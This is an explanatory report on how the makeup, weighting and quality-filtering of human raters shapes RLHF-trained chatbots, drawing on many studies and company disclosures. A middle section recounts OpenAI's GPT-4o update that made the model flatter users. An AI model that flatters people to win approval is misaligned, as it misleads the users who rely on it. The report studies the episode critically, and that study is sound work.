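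Hearts may still be worth using, since they seem to measure something about satisfaction. People who gave hearts to a larger share of messages on their first day were more likely to be using Meta AI a week later. A rise of ten percentage points went with 8% higher odds, after controlling for factors such as the number of prompts they had sent. But people who enjoy chatbots may simply give more hearts and come back more often. Meta also tried using hearts because annotators who follow a company's guidelines can miss what users care about. The middle weight of 0.1 looks like a reasonable compromise because it increased hearts with little loss of helpfulness, though safety fell about as much as with the higher weight.

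Users' approval can also decide which model a company releases. Before OpenAI launched the flattering GPT-4o update, some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI went with the users, and later called this the wrong decision. Meta found that its heart predictor forecast users' reactions to new models well, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten versions. Han and colleagues recommend using it to help decide whether to release a model, alongside separate checks on safety and accuracy. If a company uses the predictor for both training and release decisions, the same small group of people who click will influence how the model is trained and whether the company releases it.

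### Consulting the public

A few projects have tried to recruit raters, or advisers, who are more representative of the general public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults to help write principles for a model. They recruited people to match the country on age, gender, income and region. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's short statements and add their own. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes, an average of about 35 votes per person, or around 3% of the statements.

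The researchers turned the statements with broad support into principles, about half of which overlapped with Anthropic's own. They trained one research model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. The two did about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless, but the model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on a standard test. An AI used those principles to compare the model's answers, so the participants never compared any themselves. When Anthropic trained Claude 3, a released model, in 2024, it added one principle from this research, about respecting the rights of disabled people.

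In OpenAI's collective alignment survey, published in August 2025, more than 1,000 people from various countries ranked possible replies to prompts on which values differ. OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It reported that people mostly agreed with the document. Where they didn't, it changed some passages but rejected other changes, so the participants acted only as advisers. It is hard to tell from outside how much the revisions changed any model's behaviour.

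Meta's Community Alignment dataset is much larger. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, collected almost 200,000 comparisons from about 3,200 people in the United States, Brazil, India, Italy and France, or around 60 per person. The project produced a public dataset that any developer can train on, rather than a change to one of Meta's products.

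The same researchers found a problem that better recruitment can't fix. They surveyed 15,000 people across the five countries and found that people's preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models. Suppose a developer recruits a perfectly representative group and shows each person two answers that are both cheerful, cautious and secular. Someone who wants a blunt or religious answer can't say so and will pick one of the two for some minor reason, so the developer would learn almost nothing about what that person wanted. To address this, Zhang and colleagues generated sets of answers that deliberately differed, which made it easier to learn what different people prefer.

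### What developers disclose about their raters

Academic researchers often don't report who their raters were. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,603 papers on language technology from 2018 to 2025. The papers described 2,667 tasks in which people labelled, wrote or judged text. The table gives the share of tasks for which the papers reported each detail.

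| Detail | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| How the researchers recruited people | 90.4% |
| What expertise the people had | 86.5% |
| How many items they labelled | 86.0% |
| The guidelines they followed | 34.1% |
| How well they knew the language | 24.0% |
| What training they received | 18.7% |

A paper might report that it used crowdworkers but not whether they could read the language well. Papers that used people to evaluate a model's output reported less than papers that used them to build a dataset, even though such evaluations often support a paper's main claim. Reporting improved over the period, but more slowly after 2022, when the field's main conferences introduced a checklist with questions about annotation. Researchers may already have been adopting the practices it covered.

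An AI model extracted these details from the papers. On a smaller, hand-checked set, it agreed with the final labels about as often as two human readers agreed with each other. The researchers found the papers by searching for words like "human evaluation", so the sample may favour authors who take the subject seriously, and the percentages for the whole field could be lower. A team may also train its raters carefully and forget to mention it, so a missing detail doesn't prove bad practice.

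The big AI companies disclose less about their raters than many of these papers do. Their main public documents about a new model are system cards, which describe how they tested it and what risks they found. In its card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), Anthropic wrote that it hires workers through data platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour from the model, and that it uses only platforms committed to fair pay. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 (August 2025) lists "human trainers" among the sources of its training data. Neither company gave the number of raters, their countries or languages, their pay, or the share of applicants who failed screening.

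Companies have some reasons for secrecy, since their rating guidelines are valuable to competitors and raters are entitled to privacy. But they could publish totals by country, language and age without identifying anyone or revealing much that a competitor could use. Raters can't easily supply this information themselves because many have signed non-disclosure agreements. The public learned more about who was rating OpenAI's models from its small 2022 survey of 19 contractors than from the GPT-5 card three years later.

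## How much does the result change when the raters change?

Replacing some of the raters can reverse which answer training favors, or make almost no difference. The effect depends largely on how the developer combines the ratings and whether the answers differ in ways the raters care about.

### The voting rule inside RLHF

A reward model normally receives a prompt, two answers and a rater's choice, but no information about the rater. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the choice but isn't in the data, such as the rater's income. They prove that when there is hidden context, ordinary preference learning ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule.

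An answer's Borda count is the average rate at which it beats the other answers:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b} p(a,b)$$

Here p(a, b) is the share of comparisons between a and b that a wins, and |𝒜| is the number of answers. Dividing by |𝒜| doesn't change how the answers rank, so the sum is enough to find the winner.

Suppose the raters compare answers A, B and C, and a share s of them ranks the answers in that order. The rest rank them B, C, A. Only the first group prefers A to either of the others, so A beats each of them at a rate of s. B beats A at a rate of 1 − s and beats C every time, because both groups prefer B to C.

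| Answer | Summed win rate | At s = 0.60 | At s = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2s | 1.20 | 1.40 |
| B | 2 − s | 1.40 | 1.30 |
| C | 1 − s | 0.40 | 0.30 |

A wins only if 2s is greater than 2 − s, so s must exceed two thirds. When s is 0.60, B wins even though a majority prefers A to each of the other answers. When s is 0.70, A wins. Replacing one rater in ten can therefore change the winner.

The scores change only a little. In a Bradley–Terry fit, B scores 0.31 higher than A when s is 0.60, and A scores 0.16 higher than B when s is 0.70. But *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning magnifies small gaps, including those that come from how the reward model combines ratings. If τ is 0.1 and the starting model is equally likely to write any of the three answers, the trained model writes A about 5% of the time when s is 0.60 and about 83%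 of the time when s is 0.70.

B's victory at 60% can be defended as a reasonable compromise, because nobody ranks B last, while 40% of the raters rank A last. C's influence is harder to defend, because it makes the winner depend on which losing answers the raters happen to see. C is nobody's favourite, but if the developer had never generated it, A would have needed only half of the raters to win. If the developer had generated eight answers like C, A would have needed 90%.

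The theorem assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs of answers, and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score. No real project meets these conditions exactly. In their review, An and Du still treat the link between RLHF and Borda count as established, and it seems a fair approximation. The link also means raters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences, a known weakness of Borda count.

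Disagreement between raters doesn't always distort the result. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that if raters' departures from the average opinion are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every answer, the reward model ranks answers by their average value to the raters. Distortion can arise when some answers divide people more than others do. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less. Most users gain slightly, but a minority may never learn how they could afford college. No algorithm can reliably avoid such results using anonymous comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, because the same comparisons are consistent with very different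 average values.

### What happens when researchers vary the pool

In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked to 21 language models and rated their answers. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) ranked the models on everyone's ratings, then on the ratings from one region at a time. One small Llama model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven places in Africa. Some of these shifts were probably chance, since even random groups of 100 participants often disagreed about which of the top ten models was best. People also chose their own topics, so a model could drop in one region because people there asked about subjects it handled badly.

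In another experiment, the researchers let a small group choose a model for everybody. They drew groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from representative samples of the United States and Britain, as well as groups of 100 who were all male, all white or all aged 45 and over. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that suited the population badly. In the American sample, groups of men chose worse for the population than mixed groups of the same size. Groups of white participants chose better for the population on average than representative groups did, but worse for people who weren't white, which average satisfaction alone would not show.

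Even the most popular model in the American sample was people's first choice only 45% of the time when shown beside three others. A better rater pool can't fix that, because no single model can be everyone's favourite. The models are now old, and the participants were choosing between finished products, which is different from training a model.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, did train models on different groups. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. (These figures come from a regression on ordered categories, so they probably describe odds and not average scores.)

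The researchers then trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups, and repeated this with seven base models. The models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white raters' ratings scored about 5 points higher than those trained on Black raters'. These differences are modest but consistent. However, another AI model did the scoring. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but its scoring of emotional awareness may be closer to a white liberal's than to a Black or conservative rater's.

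How Ali and colleagues combined the ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. About three people rated each answer. Training on every rating cut toxicity by 24.2 points compared with an untrained model, while training on the majority verdict cut it by 15.8. That 8.4-point gap is more than twice the gap between men's and women's ratings. The larger number of labels probably doesn't explain it, because training on the average rating cut toxicity by 22.9 points, even though averaging leaves one label per answer, as a majority verdict does. A majority verdict seems to lose useful information about how many people objected and how strongly.

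Demographic groups sometimes barely differ. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) had 550 raters judge 2,262 everyday dilemmas, such as whether a manager who fears layoffs should admit it to the team, with ten raters for each dilemma. American raters, English raters and raters from elsewhere all chose the more empathetic option 42% of the time. Men and women differed by at most two points on each of the study's four traits. The largest difference between age groups was six points, on empathy, with raters under 35 choosing the empathetic option more often.

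Replacing the men in this pool with women would probably have changed little. But these are averages over hundreds of dilemmas, so two groups could disagree in opposite directions on different dilemmas and still have the same average. Only 7% of the ratings came from people who were neither American nor English, which makes the study a weak test of cultural differences. Individual raters also disagreed, often splitting evenly. The 25 language models in the study mostly did not split on those dilemmas. When asked the same question 20 times, a typical model gave the same recommendation more than 90% of the time. If a model almost always takes one side where raters split evenly, a small change in the raters could matter a great deal for that question, even if it hardly matters on average.

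People with the same nationality can also want very different things. In each of the five countries Zhang and colleagues surveyed, some people preferred religious or traditional answers and others preferred secular ones. Some also put individual freedom first, while others put security first. The language models nearly always gave secular answers that favoured individual freedom, at least in English, and these answers matched only 41% of people's preferences.

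Zhang and colleagues also measured how much such similar answers limit the effect of changing raters. They had an AI judge choose answers to prompts from PRISM as if it were a rater who always favoured one set of values, such as traditional ones. When the judge chose between ordinary model answers, the model trained on its choices beat the old one on those values only slightly more often than chance. When the researchers instead asked a single model to write four answers that represented diverse values, the win rate rose to between about 70% and 90%.

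### GPT-4o and the users' thumbs

The best-known case of a company giving a different population more influence is OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update, which added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI first tried to reduce the flattery by changing the model's system prompt, then restored the previous version.

OpenAI's account establishes that the update included the new signal and made the model noticeably more flattering, and that none of the company's required pre-release tests measured flattery. It also gives a plausible mechanism, since users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them and the main reward signal had lost influence.

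OpenAI's account doesn't establish that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings caused the flattery. The same update changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change looked beneficial alone but that together they "may have played a part". Restoring the old version worked, but it reversed all the changes at once, so it doesn't show which one was responsible. The account doesn't include the weight of the new signal or a comparison with a model trained without it.

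It is also unclear whether users' ratings were new to training. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a normal part of how it trains models. If so, the update probably gave users' ratings more weight rather than introducing them.

Even if thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings encouraged the flattery, the reason may have been the kind of feedback rather than the kind of people giving it. The same person might reward flattery in a chat about their own life but mark it down when rating someone else's chat as a contractor. In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would change the kind of feedback the company uses without changing which users provide it.

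Meta's experiment with hearts is better evidence than the GPT-4o episode that users' clicks can change a chatbot's manner, because Meta compared models that weighted that one signal differently. The GPT-4o episode mainly shows that a company can make such a change without noticing its effect.

### Reweighting the raters

A developer that knows its pool is unbalanced can correct it in several ways, but first has to decide what to estimate. Liu and colleagues call this choice the central statistical challenge, ahead of building a richer model. The developer could estimate the average opinion of a country, the opinion of its least satisfied group, or the full range of opinion.

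The simplest correction gives more weight to raters from groups that are too small. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) uses a standard formula from survey research:

$$w = \frac{\text{group's share of the population}}{\text{group's share of the rater pool}}$$

In the example with A, B and C, suppose people who prefer A are 70% of the population but 60% of the rater pool. Each of them gets a weight of 0.70/0.60, or about 1.17, and everyone else gets 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. The weighted share who prefer A is then 70%, and A replaces B as the winner. Reweighting corrects this share, s, but does not change the voting rule, so A still needs two thirds to win.

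To reweight raters by group, the developer must know which group each rater belongs to. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) distinguishes reweighting when the developer can identify individual raters from reweighting when labels are anonymous and every rater keeps an equal share. Many datasets lack the necessary information. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that the widely used dataset HelpSteer2 originally gave only the average score from five raters, though its creators later released the individual ratings.

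Reweighting also makes the results noisier. If a group is half of the population but a fifth of the pool, each member gets a weight of 2.5 and everyone else gets 0.625. By the usual formula for effective sample size, 1,000 raters weighted this way give as much precision as 640 weighted equally. The few raters from a small group also have to represent the rest of it, which is risky when people in the same group disagree as much as they did in the study by Ali and colleagues.

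Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tested reweighting on PRISM. They used an algorithm designed for citizens' assemblies to run a lottery over 145-member panels, each matching American adults on seven attributes, including age, education and religion. They trained one model on all 1,394 raters, weighting each by their chance of selection, and another on a single panel, which kept only 5,737 of the 57,750 comparisons. An AI judge compared each model's answers with those of a model trained on the unweighted pool, using principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped write for Anthropic. The reweighted model beat the unweighted one 52.0% of the time, and the single-panel model beat the unweighted one 61.8% of the time.

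Sana and colleagues conclude that choosing representative raters works better than correcting the balance afterwards by reweighting. But they also prove that the reweighted training objective equals the average of the panel objective over all the panels the lottery could draw. A single panel should therefore give a noisier version of the reweighted model, not a much better one. They drew only one panel, so its better result may have been luck. They also trained both models for the same number of steps, so the panel's model saw each comparison about 20 times, while the model trained on the full pool saw each one twice. When they trained the panel's model for fewer steps, the ranking stayed the same, but the gaps shrank slightly.

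The 52% figure is probably a better guide to the effect of rebalancing, though even that includes the effect of giving prolific raters no more weight than others. Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States, so neither figure shows how well a truly American panel would do.

### Keeping disagreement in the model

Developers can also avoid averaging across groups by training a separate model or reward model for each one, as Ali and colleagues did. This would let the college chatbot mention grants to the students who need them. But each model learns from fewer ratings, and the company has to ask users which group they belong to or guess. It also has to choose the groups, and each model still averages over disagreement within its group. If the company needs a single model, it must still combine the groups. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening,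 Gan and colleagues, 2025) discusses one method, MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the satisfaction of whoever is worst off. This protects minorities, but it can give a very small group control over the result.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, try to do without group labels. Their method uses the comparisons to work out which mixtures of opinion could have produced them, then trains a model to reflect those opinions in proportion. In the example with A, B and C, the win rates fit only one mixture of rankings, but in general they fit many. When s is 0.60, a proportional model would answer A about 60% of the time and B the rest. This is fair to both groups in one sense, but two people who asked the same question could get opposite advice. The method includes a setting that moves the model gradually towards the answer that beats every other in a head-to-head vote.

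Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to predict a distribution of approval for each answer instead of a single score. An answer that everyone finds acceptable gets a narrow distribution, and one that some people love and others hate gets a wide one. They tested this on Anthropic's early data, in which some raters had been instructed to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The reward model had no information about which instruction a rater had followed. With the helpfulness data alone, the content of the answers explained 89% of the variation in approval. With both kinds of data, it explained only 53%, so the method had detected that information was missing.

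On jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 25% of cases. One version of the new method cut this to 13% by scoring each answer at the bottom 1% of its predicted distribution, so that an answer with any serious opposition scored badly. Accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. Without this cautious scoring, the new method's rate was 32%, worse than the ordinary model's, so predicting the distribution was not enough by itself.

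Such caution makes sense when raters object that an answer is dangerous. On a political question, it would let a small minority block any answer it strongly disliked, and the chatbot might say very little. The method also can't identify who objects or why, and it was tested on raters with different instructions, not different values. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest a more modest use: having people examine the answers with the widest distributions before release. A developer could then collect more ratings on those answers alone, this time recording who gave them.

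## How do quality checks decide whose ratings survive?

Reweighting can help only groups whose ratings are still in the data. Before developers combine ratings, they usually run checks meant to catch people who click at random, misunderstand the task or get a chatbot to do it. These checks also change effective weights. Some statistical methods do so without removing anyone, by giving less weight to raters who seem less accurate.

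Most checks compare a rater's judgments with those of the developer's staff, earlier customers or fellow raters, so a careful rater who disagrees with those people on a contested question can fail the check.

### Gold questions

A gold question is a test item whose answer the developer fixed in advance. Developers use gold questions as an entry test or mix them in with ordinary work, and drop raters who miss too many. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models a company that can check only a sample of each rater's work and pays a bonus when the sample looks good enough. Raters adjust their effort to the test, so adding more gold questions improves the test much more slowly than ordinary statistical theory would suggest. The analysis implies that gold questions should have highly certain answers and look like the ordinary questions, so that raters can't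 save their effort for the test. In experiments on preference data, gold questions chosen this way revealed raters' behaviour better than standard attention checks did.

When everyone who writes the gold questions thinks alike, they may not notice that an answer is contested. Suppose a developer tests 100 careful applicants on ten gold questions about whether an answer is harmful, with a pass mark of 90%. Eight of the questions are clear. The other two are contested, though the developer hasn't noticed, and 30 applicants disagree with the official answer to both. Those 30 score 80% and fail, while the other 70 score 100% and pass. The dissenting view falls from 30% of the pool to zero, although nobody did careless work.

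Real raters also make careless mistakes. If everyone makes them on 5% of questions, an applicant who shares the developer's view passes 91% of the time and a dissenter passes 7% of the time. An applicant who shares the developer's view but makes careless mistakes on 15% of questions passes 54% of the time. A fairly careless person who agrees with the developer is therefore about eight times as likely to pass as a careful dissenter.

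Replacing the two contested questions with clear ones would let dissenters pass as often as anyone else. A developer could test its gold questions on a varied group of careful people and drop any that divide the group. A developer that only wants raters to extend its own judgment may prefer to keep the contested questions.

### Approval rates and agreement scores

Past-approval thresholds can shut a worker out after only a few rejections. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) recruited only people with approval rates above 98%, and on Mechanical Turk it also required at least 100 approved jobs. A worker with exactly 100 approved jobs can have no more than two rejections. If one customer rejects three of that worker's honest answers, the worker needs almost 50 more approvals to qualify again. Customers who approve everything, however, let careless workers keep excellent records.

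Agreement scores compare raters with one another. Two raters will sometimes agree by luck, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80% of items and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.6. A developer can compute each rater's average kappa with the other raters and remove those with the lowest averages.

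*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works. The researchers needed datasets that had kept the answers of known spammers, and only two of the 22 they considered were suitable. In one, 123 people rated the safety of 350 items, and the dataset's creators had marked 19 of the raters as spammers. In the other, 207 Mechanical Turk workers, 40 of them spammers, answered 16 questions about their working lives. The researchers compared kappa with two more elaborate methods. MACE estimates how often each rater answers without regard to the item, and CrowdTruth measures agreement while allowing for ambiguous items.

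Keeping every rater would mean classifying 85% of them correctly in the first dataset and 81% in the second, because most raters aren't spammers. In the safety dataset, kappa and MACE beat that baseline only when they removed a small share of raters, and they did best at 2–4%. In the workers' survey, no method beat it. Once the methods removed more than about 5% of raters, the average rating generally moved further from that of the honest raters. CrowdTruth also removed much of the variety in raters' answers.

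The methods failed partly because they assume that spammers answer erratically. Most of the spammers gave answers that looked like anyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. Someone who always clicks the most common answer may agree with other people more often than a careful dissenter does. The datasets' creators had identified the spammers with their own quality checks, so the study measures how well one kind of check reproduces another's results. The findings are still a good reason to remove only the very worst scorers on subjective tasks.

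Agreement scores also miss errors that raters share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that prolonged stress at work could change which answers raters prefer. If all the raters work under the same conditions, their preferences may shift together, so they would still agree. The paper presents this as a hypothesis and includes a plan for testing it, but doesn't yet have evidence that it happens.

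### The Dawid–Skene method

According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), Dawid and Skene proposed their method in 1979 to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers. A developer who knows neither the correct labels nor the raters' error rates can use it to estimate both. The method starts with a guess at the labels, uses them to calculate each rater's error rates, and then uses those rates to calculate the most likely labels. It repeats the two calculations until the results stop changing.

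The probability that an item's true label is c, given everyone's answers, is

$$P(c \mid \text{answers}) \propto \pi_c \prod_m h_m(k_m \mid c)$$

Here π_c is the share of items whose true label is c, and h_m(k_m | c) is the probability that rater m answers k_m when the true label is c. A rater's confusion matrix is the full table of these probabilities. It can describe, for example, a rater who rarely misses a harmful answer but often flags harmless ones.

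Suppose Ann, Ben, Cara, Dev and Ella each label the same 120 chatbot answers as harmful or harmless. A majority vote gives a first guess at the correct labels, with 60 answers harmful and 60 harmless. Ann and Ben both match the majority on 54 of the 60 answers in each category, so their estimated accuracy is 90%. Cara, Dev and Ella all match it on 40 of the 60 in each category, so theirs is about 67%.

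The method then goes back over the labels. Take an answer that Ann and Ben called harmful and the other three called harmless:

$$\text{harmful: } 0.5 \times 0.9^2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^3 = 0.0150$$

$$\text{harmless: } 0.5 \times 0.1^2 \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^3 = 0.0015$$

Dividing 0.0150 by the sum of the two gives a 91% chance that the answer is harmful, although three of the five raters called it harmless. The next iteration recalculates the error rates, counting this answer as 91% harmful and 9% harmless, which favours Ann and Ben over the others. If the five make their mistakes independently, two people who are right 95% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time would produce roughly these figures, so the estimates should end up near those values.

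This is a clear improvement on majority voting if Cara, Dev and Ella are careless. But the method assumes that every item has a single right label and that, given that label, each rater's mistakes are independent of everyone else's. Suppose instead that four raters share one view of harm, each with an estimated accuracy of 95%, while another rater is just as careful but disagrees with them on 20% of the answers, so her estimated accuracy is about 80%. When she calls an answer harmful and the other four call it harmless, the method gives odds of more than 30,000 to 1 that it is harmless. Her lower estimated accuracy also reduces her influence on all the other answers, including those on which her views are ordinary.

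*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) simulated 150 raters, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority, and 500 items with five ratings each. The two groups held opposite views on some of the items. Dawid–Skene, MACE, majority voting and two other methods recovered the majority's labels well, but got more of the minority's labels wrong as the groups disagreed on more items. If the groups disagree on 40% of items, a method that always returns the majority's label will be right about the minority's only 60% of the time.

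The paper's method assumes one right answer for each group rather than one for everybody. It recovered most of both groups' labels, and its estimates of raters' reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with their true reliability, compared with 0.58 for MACE. However, the simulated raters fitted its assumptions unusually well, because everyone in a group agreed unless they were answering at random. Members of real groups disagree with each other, and the method also requires the developer to know which group each rater belongs to.

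Majority voting is a reasonable fallback when a developer doubts the assumptions of the Dawid–Skene model. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) notes that voting is robust when the model is wrong, while Dawid–Skene can lose accuracy. Voting still discards the minority's label, but it doesn't reduce a dissenter's influence on other items.

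The independence assumption has become harder to defend. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) argued that it holds in practice because online raters generally don't know one another and often live far apart. But raters who have never met can now consult the same chatbot. If Cara, Dev and Ella copied the same chatbot's answers, they would win every majority vote. The method would then start from the chatbot's labels and estimate an error rate of zero for all three.

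### Peer prediction

Peer prediction is a way to pay people for honest reports when nobody knows the right answers. A rater earns more when their answers help predict other people's. Zhang, Pang and colleagues trace the idea to a 2005 paper by Miller and others in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025). The 2005 version required the organiser to know in advance how different people's answers were related. Later versions avoid this requirement by having each person answer many questions.

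One such version gives a rater a one-point bonus for matching a colleague on the same question and a one-point penalty for matching the colleague's answer to a different question. Suppose half of all answers are harmful and each honest rater is right 80% of the time. Two honest raters match on the same question 68% of the time and across different questions 50% of the time, so each scores 0.18 on average. A rater who always clicks "harmless" matches an honest colleague 50% of the time in both cases and scores zero on average.

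Under peer prediction, a careful dissenter scores higher than a lazy clicker but lower than a rater with common opinions. If she disagrees with the majority on a fifth of the questions and nearly all her colleagues belong to that majority, her score is about 0.11, which is 40% lower than theirs. She would be kept in the pool but paid less, and she might well leave.

Raters who copy chatbots cause a bigger problem. Two raters who copy the same chatbot might match on 95% of questions and earn 0.45 each, two and a half times as much as honest raters. Zhang, Pang and colleagues therefore have the organiser ask a chatbot the same questions, and they compare a rater's answers only across questions that this chatbot answered the same way. Copiers then match about as often on different questions as on the same one, so they score close to zero. Honest raters still earn something if they agree with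 one another in ways the chatbot's answers don't explain.

In tests on two sets of subjective ratings with five kinds of language model, this method was the best of those compared at identifying simulated raters who copied a chatbot or clicked at random on some of their questions. It requires the organiser's chatbot to resemble the one the raters use, and it protects much less against more calculated cheating. It also rewards human judgment only where humans differ from the chatbot, so it can reward honest work less as chatbots get better at predicting human preferences.

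### Filtering out inconsistent raters

A developer can also check whether each rater is consistent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people who gave conflicting ratings to identical or similar material. In the PRISM dataset, one person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The typical PRISM participant gave scores at least 15 points apart to more than half of the similar pairs they rated. In PluriHarms, where people rated prompts for harm from 0 to 100, someone gave 100 to a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

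This kind of check seems fairer to dissenters, because they can pass by sticking to their view. In the example with ten gold questions, all 30 rejected applicants would pass. But it can still change the results substantially. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the less consistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. On average, the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13 points higher for harm than the other half.

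One reading is that the filter removed noise. A person who scores the same danger 100 and then 0 gives a developer no clear view to follow. Since inconsistent raters tend to give lower harm scores, keeping them makes dangerous requests look more acceptable. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic traits, ideology and psychological measures explained little or none of the inconsistency, which suggests the filter doesn't mainly remove one kind of person.

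The filter may instead have removed people who take a more relaxed view of harm. These ratings measure opinions, and people can share an opinion without sharing an age, a religion or a political party. The scale may also exaggerate the pattern, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, whereas someone who uses the whole scale to draw distinctions has plenty. Ghafouri and colleagues counted conflicting ratings across 673 pairs of prompts in PluriHarms. In 392 of those pairs, one prompt was more harmful than the other, so a careful reader could reasonably score them more than 15 points apart.

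Both readings are probably partly right. Removing raters at random would also flip some close verdicts, so the leniency of inconsistent raters doesn't explain all of the 18.6%. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether this filtering produces a better reward model. A developer could learn more by showing inconsistent raters their own conflicting scores and asking which one they stand by. Raters who choose the lenient score hold a lenient view, so removing them would change whose opinion the model learns, while those who can't choose may never have had an opinion.

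### Human raters who use AI

Some raters hired for their human judgment submit a chatbot's ratings instead. The developer still thinks it is counting people, unlike a developer that openly uses AI models as graders. If 30 of 100 equally active raters copy the same chatbot, that chatbot has an effective weight of 30%, while each of the 70 honest raters has 1%.

Cox reported in September 2026 that the firms employing OpenAI's contractors had dismissed several for using AI in their work. One contractor said colleagues were "let go for it all the time", and another admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter questioning the "authenticity" of their work. Internal rules forbid contractors to use AI. They also forbid the people who review the contractors' work to use AI-detection software, which the rules describe as unreliable. Reviewers have to rely on their own judgment,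 so they probably miss some contractors who use AI and accuse some who don't. Neither OpenAI nor the contracting firms have said how many contractors lost their jobs.

Academic researchers have the same problem. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had paid online workers to write text and 44 of those had noticed AI-written answers. Of these 44, 57% had excluded such answers from their data, and 14% had kept at least some without any special treatment. About 39% had rejected workers' submissions, and 30% had taken no action. A worker's approval rate therefore depends partly on which researchers hired them. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

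Xu and Malkin measured AI use more directly in the summer of 2025. They paid 250 Americans to complete a survey about drones and privacy, and divided them among five conditions on two platforms. In four conditions, they flagged anyone who admitted using AI or whose pattern of copying and pasting suggested it. They disabled copying and pasting in the fifth, so they had to estimate AI use differently there.

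| Platform | Condition | People | Suspected of using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 5-minute survey | 50 | 8% |
| Prolific | 10-minute survey | 50 | 2% |
| Prolific | 5-minute survey, with a request not to use AI | 50 | 0% |
| Mechanical Turk | 5-minute survey | 49 | 83.7% |
| Mechanical Turk | 5-minute survey, copying and pasting disabled | 51 | At least 27.5% |

The gap between the platforms is very large even though everyone had an approval rate above 98%, so an approval rate doesn't mean the same thing on both. Some of the Mechanical Turk accounts may not have belonged to separate people, since 41% of those in the ordinary condition had closely related internet addresses.

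The differences within each platform are harder to interpret. Asking people not to use AI reduced the number of suspected AI users on Prolific from four to none, which could easily be chance. Disabling copying and pasting seemed to reduce AI use on Mechanical Turk, but 29% of the answers in that condition were low-quality, such as a bare "yes" to a question that asked for an explanation. Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used AI, so all their figures are estimates.

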